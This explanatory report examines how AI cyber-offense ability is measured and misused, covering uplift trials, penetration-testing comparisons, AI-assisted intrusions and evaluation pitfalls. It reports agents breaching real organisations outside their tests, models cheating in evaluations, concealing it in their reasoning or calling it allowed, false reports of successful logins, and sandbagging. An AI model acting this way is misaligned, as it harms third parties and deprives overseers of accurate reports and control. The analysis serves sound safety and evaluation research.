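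*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but its confidence interval is for a ratio of odds, which at these rates is larger than the ratio of the percentages (about 3.4). Readers of uplift studies should check whether a figure is a difference in percentage points, a ratio of percentages or a ratio of odds, because "12 points" and "four times" can describe the same result.

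Nobody appears to have published an adequate randomised trial of intrusion or account takeover with 2026 models. AISI's list of posts included none as of 25 November 2026. The closest experiments concern defence. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), each participant repaired two faulty programs with AI and two without, with 30 minutes for each. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Attackers may benefit in similar ways, but the tasks are too different to apply the same numbers to attacks. Somebody repairing a program has its code and can test each fix, while an intruder often can't see why an attempt failed.

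*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) offers a possible template for a cyber trial. Novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of AI training before being randomly assigned to a group, and the organisers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. A cyber trial could use a practice network so that no real accounts are harmed. However, it would also face the problem that models improve while a trial is being run and published. The biology trial tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, and Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones two months later.

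Autonomous agents also change what such a trial would measure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human guidance in Zero Energy. A novice with the same access, tools and lack of safeguards would mainly have to set it up and start it. Almost no novice in a control group would make any progress on that network, so the uplift would be close to the model's success rate, but lower if some novices failed to get it running. On a real network, a person might add more by choosing the target, phishing an employee or deciding what to do when defenders respond.

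### AISI's fraud and cybercrime framework

AISI scored the answers that models give to a would-be criminal rather than running a trial of fraud uplift, which would require volunteers to practise defrauding people. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft, which can include account takeover. Each scenario has versions for an unskilled criminal, a technically skilled one and an organised group.

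The test follows a crime through six stages, from planning to scaling up, with two questions at each stage. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures whether an answer contains material that a criminal could use directly, and "information access" measures whether it goes beyond what a web search would provide. A score of 1 means a refusal, 2 means generic information, and 4 on the actionability scale means the material is ready to use.

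Across 14 models, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6% were ready to use or better. Models gave more help when a question did not state a criminal purpose, especially on identity theft, where the average actionability score was low either way, at 1.89 without a stated purpose and 1.17 with one.

Two models with their guardrails removed gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes almost all of the high-scoring answers to open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The two altered models can't account for that alone. They were two of about 30 configurations, so if AISI asked each configuration the same number of questions, they produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. Most of the rest must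 have come from models not altered in this way.

AISI concludes that the models provided little uplift, but the study did not measure uplift directly, because no participants attempted the fraud with or without the models' answers. Experts judged what a web search would have found instead of running one. A generic answer might be enough for an experienced fraudster, while a beginner might not be able to use even a polished plan. The newest models in the test, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, date from 2025. The test covers only text, not cloned voices or agents that contact victims themselves.

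### AI agents and professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten of these testers examine a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. The team gave the same task to AI agents, including its own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to other models and a separate component checks their findings. Each tester had about ten hours, and the team scored only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

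A tester's total score is the sum of the technical complexity and severity points for every flaw they report. Severity ranges from 1 point for minor information to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity depends on how hard the flaw was to find (D) and to exploit (E). A tester who exploited the flaw gets D + E for complexity, and one who only confirmed it gets D − 0.2E. If D is 4, E is 5 and severity is 5, exploiting the flaw earns 14 points in total and only confirming it earns 8.

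| Tester | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |

The scoring deliberately gives more points for difficult work, which is a drawback for anyone interested in account compromise. An easily guessed administrator password earns few points for complexity, even though it would be very useful to an intruder. ARTEMIS also came second on severity alone, so its second place doesn't depend on this scoring choice.

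The abstract reports that the AI system came second and that "certain" versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version used only GPT-5, and five of the ten professionals beat it. The $60 is an average salary converted to an hourly rate. The study paid each professional $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours. The AI figures leave out pay for the researcher who watched the agents at all times and the university employee who monitored the network. An attacker wouldn't need either, so these figures are probably closer to an attacker's costs than to a company's.

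ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom made none. In one case, it tried default passwords, received a response that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in, when the site had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. A test that required a flag as proof, as CTFs do, would have caught the mistake.

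The professionals relied a good deal on credentials. They got into machines with default or weak passwords, used passwords found there to gain higher privileges, and copied stored credentials from Windows systems. One found a flaw in a login page that exposed users' credentials. ARTEMIS missed that flaw when it worked alone but found it when the team gave it detailed hints, so it could carry out the attack but had failed to identify where to try it.

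Agents and people also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals broke into. Their browsers would not open the server's outdated page, and ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

GPT-5 did about equally well on a standard set of CTFs whether it ran in ARTEMIS (48.6%) or in a simpler agent called CyAgent (45.9%). On the university network, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The CTF results didn't predict that difference, probably because a short exercise doesn't require the agent to keep track of thousands of machines for hours.

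The trial used a real network, but it was easier than a real attack in some ways and more restricted in others. All the testers started with a student's account. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. To protect the people who used the network, the rules prohibited phishing, which is one of the main ways to steal an account, and anything that might lock users out of their accounts, which limited password guessing. Because the trial included ten professionals and one scored run of each ARTEMIS version, the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat.

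Researchers can no longer repeat the trial exactly because the university fixed every flaw before the paper appeared. A newer model would face a different network, so its score could not be compared with those of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues plan to build reusable copies of such networks, which would let researchers compare new models with the old human results. For now, the comparison applies to models from 2025.

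## Evidence from real intrusions

Unlike the university in the penetration-testing trial, victims of real intrusions have not agreed to be attacked. Criminals and spies have used AI in such intrusions since at least 2025, and in 2026 several models under test reached real systems that the models' developers had not meant them to attack. Where investigators have explained the methods, attackers relied heavily on credentials, many of which were weak, reused or stored where an intruder could read them. These cases show that AI can help people take over accounts outside a simulation. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because many failed attacks go unnoticed and victims don't always disclose the successful ones.

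### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The group was using the public product with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

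Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic bases this estimate on the pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far too fast for a person giving instructions one at a time. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

The percentage is rough, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Anthropic also gives times for two jobs. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude then spent two to six hours on a second job, extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people contributed only about 3–5% of the working time, though that time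 included deciding whether the attack went ahead.

In the example that Anthropic describes, the intrusion began with a software flaw. Once inside, Claude collected credentials from settings files and internal services, tested them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. In the database job, it logged in with a stolen credential and copied the users' password hashes. AISI's ranges test much the same work, so GTG-1002 is evidence that they measure a skill real intruders need. The group relied mostly on standard security tools, including password crackers, and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude.

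Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of how closely people supervised the use of stolen credentials. In one, people authorised using the credentials to move through a network. In the other, they reviewed the credentials, but Claude needed their approval only to access particularly sensitive systems, which would leave it far more freedom.

Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. ARTEMIS similarly reported a failed login as successful on the university network. A false report of a working password does no harm in a capture-the-flag exercise, but in a real intrusion somebody has to try the password, and a failed login may alert the defenders.

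Anthropic considers these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it doesn't say how often they occurred. They are probably less of an obstacle now than in 2025. The Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run without a person checking their work along the way.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the group's servers, that other investigators could look for. It could see how the group used Claude but not how the group used other models. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company also has a reason to emphasise how capable Claude was, because it says in the same report that Claude's abilities are crucial for cyber defence.

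Anthropic reports how many targets the group attacked and says it broke into "a handful" of them. If that means five, the success rate was about one in six. This rate can't be compared with a score on a cyber range, because people chose the targets and helped with the attacks, Anthropic cut the campaign short by banning the accounts, and Anthropic may have missed some of the intrusions.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

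AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group after money, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also let employees log in remotely. The owners had left the firewalls' administration pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor. The attacker got in by trying commonly reused passwords on these pages and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software.

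One weak password could expose many stronger ones, because a firewall's settings file held passwords for administrators and remote users in recoverable form, along with a map of the internal network. The attacker used them to enter victims' networks and, in several organisations, copied every password hash in the Windows domain. In at least one case, the domain administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. The attacker also tried to get into backup servers, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

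According to Amazon, the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs, plan attacks and suggest next steps. Once, the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach more machines. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that a language model chose the passwords to try.

Amazon judges that AI let an attacker of low to medium skill work on a scale that would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. Amazon had no control group to measure how much AI helped. Criminals were trying default passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed, so this attacker might have broken into many of the same firewalls without AI. The claim is more convincing for the later stages, where the attacker used a large collection of custom programs to sort stolen files and map networks. Amazon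 says a collection of that size would normally point to a well-resourced team of developers.

This case is unusually well documented because the attacker carelessly left attack plans, victims' data and working notes on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon found them. The notes record failures, which investigators seldom see. The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, because targets had installed the relevant patches or closed off the services. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims.

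Those failures reflect the attacker's limits as well as the AI's, because a person was carrying out the plans and could not fix them. An agent that runs an attack itself can read the error and try something else, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. So the notes are poor evidence of what the same attacker could do with a late-2026 agent.

Even with these notes, nobody can calculate a success rate, because Amazon doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried. The 600 compromised firewalls also belonged to fewer than 600 organisations, since some owned several. Amazon has a commercial interest too, and its advice includes its own security products. But unlike Anthropic, it published the addresses of two of the attacker's servers, so other companies could search their records for them.

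### Attacks on governments in late 2026

Two attacks on government bodies in autumn 2026 drew wide attention, but officials have said very little about how either attacker worked. AI use is hard for a victim to prove, because an agent running a standard scanning tool can leave much the same traces as a person running it. Anthropic had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and Amazon had the attacker's files, but a victim often has only its own logs.

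The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 19 November that it was "an AI generated cyber campaign" and that the attackers had misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attackers.

Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity response team, had identified the tool as ARTEX, a penetration-testing program that connects language models to hacking tools. The Commission has confirmed that AI was used, but not that the tool was ARTEX. The report is plausible because CERT-EU had warned two weeks earlier of similar activity against EU bodies that "highly likely" involved ARTEX. The FBI has also warned that various attackers have used the program since at least August 2026, according to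 Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026).

The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The length of the disruption is a poor guide to how far the attackers got, because the Commission took several services offline itself as a precaution. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff "as a whole", but a breach may still have affected some of them. A spokesperson told Martin that the Commission had notified affected individuals. As of 19 November, the Commission had not said how the attackers got in, so this case can't yet count as evidence about passwords, software flaws or configuration errors.

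Even less is certain about the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department detected an incident on the evening of 26 November and, here too, took services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access and said there was no evidence that the attackers had compromised personal data (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). An attempt does not necessarily mean that the attackers logged in.

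On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the DWP attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this is the government's assessment, not a completed forensic finding. The government had not named the tools, the methods or the attackers. Until investigators publish more, AI involvement remains unconfirmed, and the attack provides no evidence about credentials.

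The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers combine programs such as ARTEX with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency says that the programs exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new abilities, but that they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. For now, they also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them easily.

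Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default and leaked credentials among the weaknesses involved, along with misconfigured infrastructure and poorly protected APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The tools often look for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords on them, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch. This resembles the attack on the firewalls, but software agents do more of the work.

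The size of the rise is unclear because coverage of the NCSC's announcement gives no count of attacks. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, since organisations that have read warnings about AI are more likely to look for it. The security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. This doesn't measure attacks, because it counts installations, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

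### Models that left their tests

AI developers have also caused intrusions unintentionally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation carried out the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the evaluation's roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

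The evidence for this breach is stronger than for GTG-1002 because it doesn't come only from the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later published their own reports.

The 1,200 agents were sharing information, so they did not decide independently whether to attack. One agent's discovery could have led hundreds of others to join in. Statistically, the 700 agents that attacked are closer to one event than to 700, so 700 out of 1,200 should not be read as a 58% chance that an agent attacks a company unasked.

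Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real organisations, but not how they got past those organisations' defences. According to the news service Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 on PyPI, a public library of Python code, ran on 15 systems. Such a package does its damage when another computer installs and runs it, so a stronger password would not have prevented this, and the 15 systems are not a count of stolen accounts.

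In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models within hours, according to the Associated Press. Probing a website means looking for weaknesses, so the incident doesn't establish that an agent got into anyone's account.

Developers can calculate a rate for such incidents more easily than outside investigators, because they can keep records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Three breaches would be a rate of 1% in 300 comparable runs, but 0.001% in 300,000. Comparable runs must give the model a similar task and a similar opportunity to reach real systems.

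### Easy targets and hard tests

The cases in which attackers used AI differ greatly in how much investigators have disclosed.

| Case | Way in | Role of credentials | Basis for saying AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | software flaw, in the example described | collected inside networks and reused | Anthropic's records of Claude's use |
| Firewall campaign | weak passwords on exposed login pages | gave entry and helped the attacker spread | the attacker's own files |
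| European Commission | unknown as of 19 November | unknown | official confirmation, without details |
| DWP | unknown as of 30 November | unknown | the government's early assessment |

Only two of these cases have a known method of entry, and just one of those relied on weak passwords. The NCSC's account covers more incidents and also describes simple methods, much simpler than finding a route through Zero Energy or writing a browser exploit.

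One likely reason is that attackers can choose their targets. Someone who only wants money has no reason to spend 15 hours on a well-defended network if thousands of other organisations have a guessable password on an exposed login page. Testers have reason to choose hard targets, because easy tasks no longer separate the leading models.

The models also differ. AISI tested some of the most capable models available with their safeguards off, while many of the attackers described by the NCSC use cheap open models. Real attacks may therefore become more sophisticated as attackers get better models, even if their aims stay the same.

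Investigators also see a biased sample, because crude attacks are more likely to be noticed. An agent that tries thousands of passwords fills the victim's logs with failed logins, while an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password may look like an employee. The known cases therefore probably make AI-assisted intrusion look simpler than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

Attackers commonly used simple ways in before the recent rise. In the year to 31 August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services, according to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many incidents involved a stolen or guessed password, and it covers attacks with and without AI.

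The main tests leave out much of this, since 3CB does not cover password spraying or reuse and AISI's ranges begin inside the network. A test closer to the firewall campaign would give a model many ordinary simulated organisations, some with weak passwords and some with lockouts or a second factor. The score would be the number of accounts the model took over for a given budget. A model could do well on this test without being able to solve any hard range.

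The hard ranges are still relevant to attackers who get in by simple means. The firewall attacker often had working credentials and access to the internal network, but could not get further when the remaining machines were well protected. The Astra models started from a similar position in Zero Energy, but without credentials, and got through it. If such an attacker obtained an equally capable model without safeguards, a weak firewall password could put much better protected accounts at risk.

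## What makes scores too high or too low

A test score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. A small token budget, poor tools or active safety filters can make a model look less capable than it is, while tasks with published solutions or an unmonitored network can make it look more capable. Even an accurate score measures only ability, so estimating the potential harm also requires information about attackers and their victims.

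### Token budgets

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed a model's score on hacking tasks, because models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. To see if this had changed, AISI and Irregular ran some of their private tasks with much higher limits (50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

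AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

s(T) = s₀ + k × log₂(T/T₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, and k is the gain per doubling of the budget. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens. The pattern must break down eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

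A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, offers a reason for the steady rise. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs for it, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets models complete longer tasks, and a low cap excludes the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens.

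A cap on tokens can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an older model solves 20% of tasks with 2 million tokens and a newer one solves 15%, but each doubling of tokens adds 2 percentage points to the older model's score and 6 to the newer one's. A test capped at 2 million tokens would rank the older model higher, though the newer one would lead 27% to 24% at 8 million.

| Token budget | Older model | Newer model |
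|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 15% |
| 4 million | 22% | 21% |
| 8 million | 24% | 27% |
| 32 million | 28% | 39% |

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap can understate their abilities. In an invented example, a tester with a 2-million-token cap would rank the older model first and might conclude that progress had stalled, but with 32 million tokens the newer model leads by 11 points.

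In AISI's own estimates, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower cap, a trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, and they would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This conversion is rough because AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. The 14-hour horizon is also uncertain because it is longer than any task in AISI's suite.

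AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its main trend to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. But the cap is far below what an attacker could afford. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive.

Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. A bigger token budget lowers this figure as long as it turns failures into successes, and raises it once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that still fail. The figure is more useful than a success rate for judging whether an attack would be profitable.

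Even 50 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on 71 of AISI's CTFs were still improving at that limit, though a gain of just one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving.

### Weak tools, refusals and deliberate failure

A model also needs suitable software around it. On the university network described earlier, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high in one agent as in another, so a tester who tried only the weaker agent would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

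Allowing only one answer can also make scores too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that scores on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity rose by 6 to 17 percentage points when models could submit again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was 25 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 if they didn't. AISI's hacking tasks give this feedback. A login page does too, but only for a limited number of tries.

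Refusals lower a score without measuring skill, and how often a model refuses depends heavily on the wording of the test. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) compared an existing set of openly criminal requests with 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask during ordinary work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8% of the criminal requests and 93% of the technical questions. It answered only 55% of the technical questions correctly, so compliance is also a poor measure of skill.

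A test can also be too easy or too hard to separate models. Two models that both score zero, or both score 100%, may still differ greatly in ability. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had mostly saturated the company's older tasks, even those it had rated hard, but that at first no model could solve any of its new attack scenarios.

Finally, a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to spot than a refusal because it can look like an ordinary mistake. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to identify the ones that are. The game compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Sandbagging is a reason to doubt low scores but not high ones, because a model can't fake recovering a hidden flag.

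### Memorised answers

Solutions that a model saw in training can raise its score considerably. Suppose a model has memorised the solutions to 20 of 100 tasks and can solve 40% of the other 80. It will score 52%, although its success rate on new tasks of the same difficulty is 40%.

Irregular keeps its tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public ones, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. OpenAI built its newer set of browser flaws for a similar reason. But a private task can resemble a public one closely enough for a memorised method to work. This isn't necessarily an error for a tester interested in real attacks, because human intruders also reuse methods they have read about. The score is misleading only if readers take it as the success rate on unfamiliar targets.

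A model with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. In one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. Cutting off access would prevent such searches, but would make the test less realistic and might lower the score.

### AISI's cheating study

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of how often models cheat in its hacking tests. The paper defines cheating as reaching a goal by an unintended shortcut that breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI had not told any of the models to cheat.

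Another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and the actions, and looked for any attempt to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

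| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about 3 points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

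These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's solved tasks were false. AISI staff read the records before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the scores they have reported. Undetected cheating could still be inflating those scores. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Common ways models cheated included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

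Counting an attempt like this as a success would make the score too high, because a model that breaks into the scoring system hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. But it has shown that it can break into a computer, and an attacker would not care that the computer was out of scope. It has also shown a tendency to attack systems unasked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A tester who merely deletes the run loses both pieces of evidence.

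Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check. They didn't consistently report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action but said the rules allowed it, and they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Reading their reasoning was not enough either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The same gaps would make it harder to find signs of sandbagging in a model's reasoning.

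Old results may need checking too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found agents using their tools to cheat. It built software to search the records of its past tests for more cases.

### Tests without defenders

Most hacking tests let a model fail in ways a defender could notice, as often as its budget allows. To see how much this can matter, suppose an attack has five steps. On each try, the model has a 20% chance of completing the current step and a 10% chance of alerting a defender, who ends the attack. Otherwise nothing happens and the model can try again.

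Without the defender, a model with enough tokens would complete all five steps nearly 100% of the time. With the defender, its chance of completing a step before detection is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two in three, so its chance of completing all five is (2/3)⁵, about 13%. Real detection rates vary widely between companies, and a model might behave more cautiously if it knew someone was watching. Even so, a model's success rate on an undefended network is a poor estimate of its success rate on a defended one.

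### Capability and risk

Even if all these errors were corrected, a score would still not measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A solved hacking task identifies a hazard and gives some indication of frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But whether they adopt it also depends on other things, such as whether it saves money, lets them attack more victims or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables to attack.

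Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by 2023, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Another organisation's count of attacks fell sharply after a provider of free domain names shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited phishers, but they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

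They applied the same reasoning to their 100 technical questions, judging the risk to be only moderate even though the best of three 2024 models answered slightly more than half correctly. The models sped up familiar techniques without making new ones possible, and users still needed technical knowledge. That judgement is now out of date. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude carried out most of the tactical work itself, and the attacker who broke into 600 firewalls had only low to medium skill. Capability and risk are still distinct, but attackers have since adopted the technology more widely.

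A practical reason to measure capability is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has had a chance to misuse it. At that point, the developer can't observe how often attackers will use the model or how much damage they will do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a related counterargument, that broad testing serves as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They accept that risk frameworks are incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities.

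Both sides have a point. Before release, developers can do more than measure success rates. They can also compare AI with the tools attackers already have and include costs, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend.

### Turning scores into expected harm

Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing quantities. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used results from Cybench, a set of 40 CTFs, to get experts' estimates of the chance that an attacker would succeed in creating malware. It found that the models of the time provided a slight uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. They used the method set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025),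 which calculates harm from four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues began with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They treated scouting and preparation as certain to succeed and estimated these chances for the steps that lead to the theft of the data:

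| Step | Most likely chance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a flaw in an exposed application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |

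Stealing credentials has no row of its own because the model includes it under gaining higher privileges. Each chance is for an attacker who has completed the previous step, so multiplying them gives about an 8% chance of completing all eight steps. The chance of completing the whole attack is lower, since the group still has to encrypt the systems and extort the victim.

The 8% is very uncertain. Multiplying the low ends of the experts' ranges gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 47%. The eight estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues repeatedly draw random values from the ranges and report the spread of the results.

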